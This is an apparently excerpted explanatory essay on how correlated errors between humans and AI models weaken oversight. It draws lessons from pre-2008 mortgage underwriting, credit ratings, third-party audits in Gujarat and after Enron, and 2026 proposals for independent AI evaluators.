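People and AI models learn from much of the same written record, so their errors may be related even if they never consult each other. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of people with AI models on AI safety judgments. They were about equally accurate, with the committees at 62.5 percent and the models at 65.3 percent. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between two AI models but well above zero. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found positive correlations, including a strong one on forecasting questions. Prompting models to reason differently from people did not reliably reduce these correlations.

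The next table shows what effect a correlation of 0.41 would have if it held between the person and each of the three models in the earlier example, assuming the lender gives the person the best possible weight.

| Person added to three models | Variance if the person is independent | Variance if the correlation is 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as one model | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Three times the error variance | 0.66 | 0.84 |

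The equally accurate person still helps considerably, but the less accurate person adds almost nothing because the three models alone reach 0.85. Whether weaker reviewers are worth keeping therefore depends heavily on how independent they are, which a lender would have to measure.

In a venture forecasting tournament reported in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the judgments of the best human forecaster and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, brought no improvement. Neither did any other human-model pairing the study examined. The study combined judgments made separately, so the people had not simply copied the AI.

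Spiro's results also suggest that people and models share some biases. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of events that the models later overestimated. The correlation was 0.87 across five topics, too few to establish a pattern. If the pattern is real, models probably learned these biases from people, and a human reviewer would be least helpful on the topics where both are biased.

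### When reviewers see the AI's answer first

Automation bias makes it harder for reviewers to judge independently once they have seen the AI's answer. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with the AI in 70 percent of cases where it missed an abnormality and 76 percent of cases where it raised a false alarm. With the AI's help, agreement between readers rose from 26 to 72 percent, and their accuracy rose from 68.9 to 90.0 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50. A hospital would be right to use such a system, even though its readers would then share more mistakes with readers at other hospitals using it.

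Showing reviewers the outputs of several models may increase the pressure to agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people relied more on AI when a panel of three models agreed. One dissenting model partly reduced this pressure but did not necessarily improve decisions. A mortgage reviewer who sees three models' outputs favor approving a loan may treat them as three independent opinions, even though correlated errors make them worth little more than one.

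People sometimes resist AI influence. In the breast-screening study described earlier, second readers were better at correcting an AI's mistaken first reading than a human's. Spiro also looked for signs that AI had influenced expert forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict, but mostly because both moved toward the truth. After accounting for this, a gap of 10 percentage points between the forecasters and the models was associated with a further shift of only 0.23 points, which could easily be due to chance.

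That result is weak evidence that people stay independent. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after February 1, 2023, when few people could have made a habit of consulting a chatbot. The forecasters were also far more accurate than the models Spiro tested, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. Loan reviewers with a target of 50 files a day may behave very differently.

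A lender can keep reviewers' judgments independent by having them record a decision before they see the AI's answer, then combining the two. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that this can preserve an extra source of evidence, but that seeing the AI's advice first can give reviewers knowledge they lack. Reviewing every file this way would remove most of the savings from automation. A cheaper option is to have reviewers judge a random one in twenty files without AI. If forty reviewers once read everything, two could do this. They would catch few errors, but the lender would learn how often people and the model make the same mistakes.

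### Alternatives to human diversity

Buying from several leading providers may add little independence, and an older or smaller model may add more. On one of Hossain and colleagues' two datasets, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. But independence did not always improve the final decision. On that dataset, a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5 percent of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the other dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

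Giving AI agents more information may do more to keep them from all making the same choice than using models from different vendors. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 AI agents hiring freight carriers. On the first day, agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini all favored the same carrier. Splitting the agents among the three vendors had no clearly detectable effect on market concentration, but showing them how much capacity each carrier had left reduced it by a third. The agents' problem was crowding, though, not necessarily poor judgment, since the favored carrier may well have been a good choice for the first agent to book it.

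Another approach is to train separate systems on the knowledge of different groups. In the model from Acemoglu and colleagues' paper on AI aggregation, each person starts with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages their views with those of the people they listen to. An AI system combines everyone's views and feeds the result back to them. Because people listen mostly to their own group, the views of a large group already count for too much, and an AI that retrains quickly on current views reinforces the distortion. Above a certain updating speed, practically no way of weighting the training data improves learning across the full range of conditions studied. If one group is twice as large as the other and both rely on the AI equally, giving the larger group more than 80 percent of the weight always makes the eventual consensus less accurate than it would be without AI.

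In the model, local systems, each trained on the views of people who know a particular topic, improve learning on every topic. Replacing them with one global system harms learning on at least one topic, but not necessarily all. The result assumes that people rely most on the system covering the topic they know. In lending, this would favor separate fraud tools for farm loans and city apartments, each trained on the judgments of people who handle those loans. Such tools could preserve diversity between fields, but only while each field still has people who have their own evidence.

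Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether developers can get some of the benefits of independence by using a single dataset to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. If a model trained on a random sample has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant, three models trained on separate samples of the same size all reject that applicant only 0.8 percent of the time, but they need three times as much data. For some learning methods, training repeatedly on the same data with different random choices also makes a joint failure much less likely.

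Retraining a model cannot supply evidence missing from its data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a creditworthy group with an unusual kind of income. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject everyone in the group. With 5,000 people the chance falls to 0.7 percent, so more data can solve this problem at a moderate cost. More data would not help if lenders' records listed one type of forged payslip as genuine, because every model would learn the same mistake. A reviewer who calls the employer could still discover the forgery.

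## Mortgage screening and credit ratings before 2008

American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis is the best-known case of an industry that gave up human judgment at several successive stages. Lenders let software decide on ordinary applications, subprime lenders sold most of their loans to investors, and many of those investors relied on credit ratings instead of examining the loans. When borrowers began to default in large numbers, the losses spread to people who had taken no part in these decisions. The evidence on lenders' use of software mostly favors it, which suggests that automation did not start the trouble.

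### Automated underwriting

In the early 1990s, underwriters (the reviewers who decide whether an application meets a lender's standards) read loan files by hand. Most followed guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Whenever interest rates fell and homeowners rushed to refinance, lenders ran short of underwriters. In 1995 Freddie Mac released an automated underwriting program called Loan Prospector, and Fannie Mae released one called Desktop Underwriter. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that some lenders ran every application through one of the programs and had people examine only those it did not accept. The share of eligible loans that went through the programs rose from less than a quarter in early 1997 to just over 60 percent by 2001.

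Underwriters stopped exercising judgment on the loan files that underwriting software accepted. Freddie Mac kept the rules of its Loan Prospector program secret, so lenders could not see exactly why it had accepted a loan. Lenders saved little at first. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that loans closed only about four days sooner. Fannie Mae later estimated savings of up to $1,500 a loan (cited in Gates, Waldron and Zorn, *Automated Underwriting*, 2003).

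Gates and colleagues, who worked at Freddie Mac, also describe a direct comparison of human underwriters with the software. In 1995 Freddie Mac bought nearly 1,000 loans from one lender's affordable-housing program. Its underwriters rated the loans, the researchers ran them through Loan Prospector, and Freddie Mac then tracked which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on payments.

| Who accepted the loan | Share of loans | Delinquency rate (average = 1) |
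|---|---|---|
| Software and people | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Software only | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| People only | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Neither | 27.7% | 1.52 |

Borrowers whose loans the software accepted fell behind on payments about a fifth as often as the average, whether or not human reviewers also accepted the loans. The reviewers took six months to rate the loans, but the ones they accepted performed no better than the ones they rejected. A version of the software from 2000 would have accepted 87 percent of the same loans, and the delinquency rate among those was still below average.

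Freddie Mac had an interest in the result, and the sample came from a single lender. The lender's underwriters had approved every loan before Freddie Mac bought it. The test therefore shows that a second human review added nothing, but it could not measure how many bad applications the underwriters had already rejected.

Outsiders gained from this step. Gates and colleagues applied successive versions of Loan Prospector to the same 2002 applications. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52 percent of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83 percent.

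### Shared rules and house prices

Underwriting software sped up lending decisions and also changed some of them. Human underwriters normally refused borrowers whose debt payments would exceed 36 percent of their income, but Loan Prospector sometimes accepted 72 percent if the borrower had other strengths, such as a large down payment. Fannie Mae's program mostly applied the old manual guidelines until about 1997.

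Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used this difference to separate the effect of automation from the effect of new rules. Lenders mostly chose the program of whichever company already bought their loans, so the choice had little to do with local housing markets. Lenders that adopted Loan Prospector increased the share of their loans above 2.5 times the borrower's income by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 22 percent. House prices rose an extra 1.8 percent over three years where these lenders' market share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher. Adopting Fannie Mae's program, which automated decisions without changing the rules much, had no significant effect on prices.

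The higher prices were a pecuniary externality, since families who borrowed nothing from these lenders paid more for their houses and sellers received more.

In an example of the monoculture described earlier, common software also made distant housing markets more alike, because a change in its rules reached every lender that used it. The estimates imply that if two different lenders, each with a tenth of the market in a different county, both adopted Loan Prospector, the correlation between the two counties' house price growth would rise by 0.27. The typical effect was small because most pairs of counties had much weaker links through shared software. An increase of one standard deviation in these links raised the correlation by only about 0.01.

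Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extend their estimates to the whole country and calculate that the programs could account for 16 percent growth in house prices between 1993 and 2005. They warn that the result depends on strong assumptions, especially that later adopters had the same effect as early ones.

### Loans made for sale

Securitization turns loans into securities. A lender sells its mortgages, a bank pools thousands of them, and investors who buy the securities receive the borrowers' payments. Subprime loans are mortgages to riskier borrowers at higher interest rates. Lenders or their banks securitized less than 30 percent of them by value in 1995 and more than 80 percent in 2006.

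A lender that sells a loan has much less reason to have its loan officers collect soft information, such as whether an applicant's employer is about to close or an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. Collecting it takes time, and the lender cannot easily prove to a distant buyer that it has done so. The buyer therefore pays according to the credit score and the size of the down payment, and a lender that skips this work receives the same price.

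A statistical model that used to work can fail when a lender stops interviewing applicants. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 10 of them would default. A loan officer identifies six of those 10 in interviews and rejects them, so four of the 94 approved borrowers default, or 4.3 percent. A model fitted to those loans will predict a 4.3 percent default rate for anyone with that score. If the lender then stops interviewing, all 100 get loans and 10 percent default. The loan data were accurate, but they reflected the loan officer's screening as well as the borrowers' risk.

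Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found this pattern in subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. They fitted a default model to loans made before 2001, when lenders securitized about 35 percent of subprime loans, and applied it to later loans, of which lenders securitized about 70 percent on average. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted within two years, and the model had missed more than half of those defaults. Its errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, about whom soft information matters most, and smaller for loans with full documentation of income and assets. The figures here come from the 2009 version of the paper.

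Lenders' pricing also changed. Credit scores and down payments explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Better credit scores could explain some of that increase, but they would not make the default model's predictions worse. Falling house prices are a stronger alternative explanation for the model's errors, but about half of the error remained when Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year and included later changes in house prices.

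Loan officers stopped asking applicants questions that the data fields did not cover. This saved lenders money but led to more defaults, and investors bore most of the losses.

### The dispute over the 620 cutoff

A more direct test comes from credit scores. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) compared borrowers just above and just below 620 on the FICO scale, a widely used measure of creditworthiness. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are almost identical, but investors were more willing to buy loans above the line. The sample of more than a million subprime loans from 2001 to 2006 had more than twice as many securitized low-documentation loans just above 620 as just below. The loans above the line defaulted more often, by 10 to 25 percent of the average default rate of 5 percent, even though they should have been slightly safer. Fully documented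 loans had a similar cutoff at 600, but defaults there did not differ significantly.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but reject securitization as the explanation. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to examine borrowers below 620 more carefully. Lenders may have followed that advice even on loans they meant to keep. Using data that covered both sold and unsold loans, Bubb and Kaufman found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not. The cutoff also remained in 2008 and 2009, after private securitization had collapsed.

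Keys and colleagues answered that this analysis mixed two markets, one in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans and one in which private firms did. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the markets overlapped, since at least 18 percent of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also objected to studying low-documentation loans separately, because how much documentation a lender demands is part of its screening. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig used data on both sold and unsold loans and again concluded that securitization had weakened screening of low-documentation subprime loans.

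The cutoff is therefore weak evidence that selling loans caused careless lending. It is better evidence that careful screening reduces defaults, because both sides think lenders screened borrowers below 620 more closely. If the estimate is right, the closer screening prevented roughly one default for every 100 to 200 low-documentation loans. Assuming each default loses $60,000, that would be worth $300 to $600 a loan. A lender could reasonably pay for closer screening on risky files and skip it on safe ones, which is close to what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had recommended.

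Bubb and Kaufman also point out that lenders securitized 65 percent of new mortgage lending in 1993, close to the 68 percent in 2006. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had long used guidelines, audits and the right to return bad loans to keep lenders careful, and selling loans is much less dangerous when the buyer checks them.

### Ratings in place of investors' own analysis

Most buyers of subprime securities did not check individual loans. A pension fund that wanted to examine a pool of 5,000 mortgages would have needed its own analysts and data, as would any other investor in the pool. It was much cheaper for everyone to rely on one rating from an agency such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch. Sharing an assessment can be efficient, but any mistake in it then affects all the investors who rely on it.

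Regulation gave brokers and banks another reason to rely on ratings. Since 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission had let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from recognized agencies. Under rules that American bank regulators adopted in 2001, a bank typically needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities with one of the top two ratings. A bank could sell its mortgages, buy highly rated securities backed by similar mortgages, and cut its required capital by 60 percent. It got no such reduction for doing its own analysis and correctly finding the securities risky.

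The agencies had a conflict of interest too. Since the early 1970s they had charged the companies that issued securities instead of the investors who used the ratings. An issuer of mortgage securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. A few large banks arranged many of the deals, so an agency that was strict with one of them could lose a lot of business.

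The agencies' models also left out much of what a loan officer might know. Rajan and colleagues note that the models estimated risk from recorded data such as credit scores and property location. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent, after lenders had made the loans.

### How the models treated correlated defaults

Banks divided each pool of loans into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, so the top tranche lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. Its safety therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together.

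A common way to model this gives every borrower a score made up of two parts, one shared by all borrowers (the state of the economy) and one personal. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold. The correlation, ρ, determines how much weight the shared part gets. For a very large pool, the chance that more than a fraction x of borrowers default is

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ]

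where p is each borrower's chance of default and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The table applies the formula to an invented tranche that loses money if more than 20 percent of borrowers default.

| Each borrower's chance of default | Correlation of 0.05 | Correlation of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 12% |

At the lower default rate and correlation, the tranche looks almost perfectly safe. Doubling the default rate or raising the correlation to 0.20 makes a loss about 200 times as likely, and doing both makes it about 1,000 times as likely. Lax screening raises the default rate, and a national fall in house prices raises both the default rate and the correlation between defaults.

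Banks made the problem worse by pooling lower tranches from many deals into new securities, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and obtaining top ratings for most of each CDO. Suppose a CDO holds 100 such tranches, each with a 4 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 20 fail is almost zero. If they only fail together, when house prices fall nationwide, the chance is 4 percent.

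The agencies allowed for correlation but had little data from which to estimate it. National house prices had not fallen sharply since the 1930s, and the subprime market was young. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, reported that Moody's model gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices.

### The losses

House prices began to fall in 2006. An index of the top-rated tranches of subprime securities fell about 45 percent in eight months from July 2007, and Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Commission. Investors bore the first losses, but losses also reached people living near foreclosed homes, workers who lost their jobs, and taxpayers, who had not saved anything by skipping checks.

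However, a downgrade is not the same as a loss. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed private mortgage securities until 2013 and found that those with triple-A ratings had lost an average of only 2.3 percent. Their study did not cover CDOs, where top ratings failed much more badly. The ratings of ordinary mortgage securities therefore failed less badly than the fall in market prices suggested. Part of the damage occurred because investors had relied on ratings and so could not tell which securities were sound.

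### Whether optimism mattered more than screening

*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) makes the strongest case against blaming automation. It argues that lenders were responding reasonably to evidence when they let people borrow more relative to their income. Lenders' models had shown that the ratio of debt payments to income at the time of a loan is a poor predictor of default. People usually default after losing a job or suffering some other shock, which can also happen to borrowers with low ratios.

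The timing also supports this view. Low-income borrowers took out relatively larger loans in the 1990s, as the rules loosened, but during the 2000s boom average loan sizes rose by similar percentages at all income levels. Foote and colleagues conclude that rising house prices caused the growth in loans, rather than the reverse. Defaults followed because borrowers and lenders both expected prices to keep rising.

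Expectations about house prices matter because a borrower who can't make the payments can usually sell the house. Suppose a family borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 house and then loses its income. If the house is now worth $220,000, the family sells it and repays the lender. If it is worth $160,000, a sale leaves a debt of $20,000 that the family cannot pay, so it defaults. The quality of the underwriter's decision is the same in both cases.

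Johnson and Tzur-Ilan dispute part of this account. They found that the new rules increased borrowing at all income levels, so similar growth across incomes does not rule out looser lending as a cause. Lenders also adopted the software gradually, which fits the rise in national prices better than the immediate adoption that Foote and colleagues assumed. But Johnson and Tzur-Ilan accept that optimism may have amplified the effect they measured, so both explanations can be partly right.

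Foote and colleagues suggest that the technology may have let the boom grow by making it easier to act on optimistic beliefs. The old limit on debt payments poorly predicted which borrowers would default, but it slowed everyone's borrowing when house prices rose faster than incomes. A test like Freddie Mac's, which compares one loan with another, could not have detected that benefit.

### Automation, selling the risk and conflicts of interest

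This episode had at least three possible causes, which would need different remedies, but comparisons with AI often treat it as a single failure of judgment.

Automation on its own looks the least harmful. Freddie Mac's software predicted defaults better than its underwriters did, and Fannie Mae's early program had no clear effect on house prices. Subprime lenders, whose loans later performed badly, showed little interest in either program at first. More recently, *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) found that technology-based lenders processed mortgages faster than others without more defaults. Automation was dangerous mainly because many lenders came to depend on the same rules.

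Selling risk to others can weaken a lender's screening even if people make every decision. In the opening example, dropping the reviewers saved the lender 10 units and caused 13 units of expected harm, of which the lender bore 4. With the same software and reviewers, it would have borne 11 units if it had kept all its loans. That is more than it saved, so it would have kept the reviewers. Rajan and colleagues' results support this mechanism, though they cannot fully separate it from the housing cycle.

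Conflicts of interest can corrupt human judgment as well as automated judgment, so keeping a person in charge offers little protection if that person's employer profits from a lenient answer. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs rated by a leading agency. The agency's analysts often departed from its main model in ways that made the triple-A portion larger, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Investors would have been better off if the analysts had followed the model.

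The causes also reinforced each other. Lenders could sell carelessly made loans because ratings reassured the buyers, and the ratings were wrong partly because the agencies assumed in their models that lenders were still careful. A firm that automates its decisions today but keeps the risk, and is not paid for favorable results, resembles the lenders of the 1990s more than the subprime lenders of 2006.

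### Attempts to rebuild credit judgment

After the crisis, governments tried to make investors and banks assess credit for themselves again. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board published principles asking authorities everywhere to do the same, and banks and large investors not to rely mechanically on ratings.

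It was easier to change the rules than to rebuild banks' skill at judging borrowers. American bank regulators had removed credit ratings from their capital rules by 2013, but for securitized loans they mostly replaced them with a formula. The formula uses the tranche's place in the order of losses and the share of underlying loans that are behind on payments, so a bank can apply it without judging the borrowers. The regulators also added one requirement aimed at judgment. A bank that cannot show its supervisor that it thoroughly understands a securitization must hold a dollar of capital for every dollar invested.

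State insurance regulators tried another approach from 2009, hiring the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on the mortgage securities that insurers held. Issuers no longer paid for the assessment, which removed that conflict of interest, but every insurer now depended on one outside firm's model.

In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress also required firms that securitize mortgages to keep 5 percent of the risk, as Bubb and Kaufman describe. Regulators later exempted loans that met certain standards, which covered most ordinary mortgages. Even where the rule applies, a 5 percent share is a weak incentive to screen loans carefully. If screening a loan costs $200 and prevents $500 of expected losses, a lender that keeps 5 percent of the risk avoids only $25 of those losses by screening.

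A 2014 FSB peer review found that the United States and the European Union had gone furthest in removing references to ratings, while many other authorities had struggled to find alternatives. Firms' own ability to assess credit remained a concern, especially at smaller institutions, where a team of analysts is expensive.

In December 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets global capital standards for banks, proposed dropping credit ratings from its standard method for measuring the risk of loans to banks and companies. Many respondents objected that the alternatives were too crude, and a year later the Committee brought ratings back. The final rules of 2017 require banks that use ratings to do their own analysis as well. If that analysis shows more risk than the rating implies, the bank must hold more capital, but if it shows less, the bank gets no reduction.

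## Whether a market for audit and review can supply the capacity

A small bank that cannot afford a team of credit analysts could hire a specialist firm instead. A mortgage lender that has replaced its reviewers with a scoring model could likewise hire a firm to review loans. Companies already buy outside checks on their accounts, factories and computer security. Firms that sell checks on automated decisions might therefore preserve oversight capacity after other firms have given it up.

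### What specialists do well

Review has large fixed costs. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to maintain a library of known forgeries and train people to use it, plus $20 for each file someone reads. A lender that reads 10,000 files a year spends $120 per file. A specialist that reads 200,000 files for twenty lenders spends $25 per file, so it can sell review to lenders that would otherwise drop it.

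Specialists also stay in practice. If a lender has people read only one file in twenty, its few remaining reviewers see little. A specialist that reads one file in twenty for twenty such lenders reads as many files as one of them did when its staff read every file. It also has a better chance of noticing a new kind of forgery early, because it sees applications from across the industry.

Outside reviewers cannot do everything that a lender's own reviewers did. They usually read a sample of decisions after the lender has paid out the loans. A 5 percent sample will probably reveal a faulty rule that affects every file, but it will miss 95 percent of one-off mistakes.

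### Buyers who cannot judge a review, or prefer a lenient one

A lender cannot easily see how carefully an outside firm has reviewed its files. Suppose a careful review costs the firm $40 and is worth $60 to the lender, while a careless one costs $10 and is worth $15. If half the firms are careful and the lender cannot tell which, it will pay at most $37.50, the average value of a review. Careful firms lose money at that price and leave the market. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars.

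Other buyers know what they are getting and prefer leniency. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages for investors hired outside firms to check samples of the loans. Clayton Holdings, a leading review firm, found that 28 percent of the loans it examined between January 2006 and June 2007 fell short of the required standards, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The banks accepted 39 percent of those loans anyway, or about 11 percent of all the loans Clayton examined. Clayton had found the problems, but it worked for the banks, not the investors who would bear the losses.

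### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to fix such a market comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. The rules already included many of the usual safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely read them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees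 for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

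Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system lowered this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's work under each, so the auditors apparently already knew how to measure pollution.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and could now find out about them. People living near the plants benefited without paying for any audit.

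Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business. Neither change would work if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Other evidence in the study suggests that the second-year bonuses improved accuracy further.

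Repeat visits by inspectors make a large specialist auditor easier to keep honest than a small one, because an auditor who invents readings for many clients is more likely to be caught. If inspectors revisit one plant in five at random, an auditor who invents readings at a single plant has an 80 percent chance of escaping detection. An auditor who does so at 15 plants, the most that one team could audit in a year, has a chance of less than 4 percent.

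The experiment is most relevant to work that a second person can repeat. A regulator could give an auditor's loan files to another reviewer and compare the results. Tests of an AI model for dangerous abilities are harder to check this way. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If two careful evaluators can reach different answers, a mismatch does not prove that either was careless. Paying them to agree might then only teach them to give the expected answer.

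### Company accounts after Enron

The United States adopted some similar reforms for company auditors in 2002. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors, instead of management, responsible for hiring the auditor. A new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. A levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for the inspections. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the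 Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

Public inspection seems to improve private audits. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including some in countries that barred American inspectors. The auditors subject to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

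Two decades of inspection have not made poor audits rare. The board's inspectors concluded that the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the figures were 26 and 20 percent. A poorly supported opinion can still be correct, and the rate across all audits is probably lower because inspectors choose riskier audits to examine.

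Inspections also lose their value if auditors know where inspectors will look. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to examine, partly by recruiting the board's staff. They reworked some of those audits before the inspections. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

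The audit market became more concentrated around the time of the reforms. More than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 law, according to a 2011 study by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox. Those firms had done worse work than the ones that stayed, so their clients probably gained. But in 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that the four largest firms audited 98 percent of the 1,500 or so largest public companies. A regulator can hardly threaten to close one of the four, because its clients would have few other firms to turn to.

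### The market for AI evaluators in late 2026

Outside evaluation of advanced AI models is much newer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When evaluators do see private information, the developer can strongly influence the timing, the scope and whether the results are published. The paper proposes standard assurance levels that would tell readers how much they have to take on trust in a given audit. These could help buyers distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one, though thorough audits would cost more.

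An evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies can still depend on them for access. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, relies on donations and does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs the companies' permission to see anything private.

Legislators have begun to create demand for audits by law. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require an independent evaluation every four months. AI companies disagree about it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI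 Over State AI Safety Bill*.

The main federal proposal is *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which members of both parties introduced in the House on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. These verifiers would see unredacted records, question staff, and, at least every six months, report to the government and the developer at the same time.

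Under the bill, a verifier could lose its license if the protections it had approved proved inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but the threat is weak if officials wait for a disaster before acting. If careless approval has a 2 percent chance of leading to a visible failure each year, a careless verifier has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one. The government could act sooner by ordering a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, much like the repeat visits in Gujarat, but the bill would not require it to do so for any fixed share of assessments.

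The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without that protection, few organizations might accept work that could expose them to claims for billions of dollars. But with it, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill also needs records made at the time of each decision and truly independent verification.

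In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce but would not need a license. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

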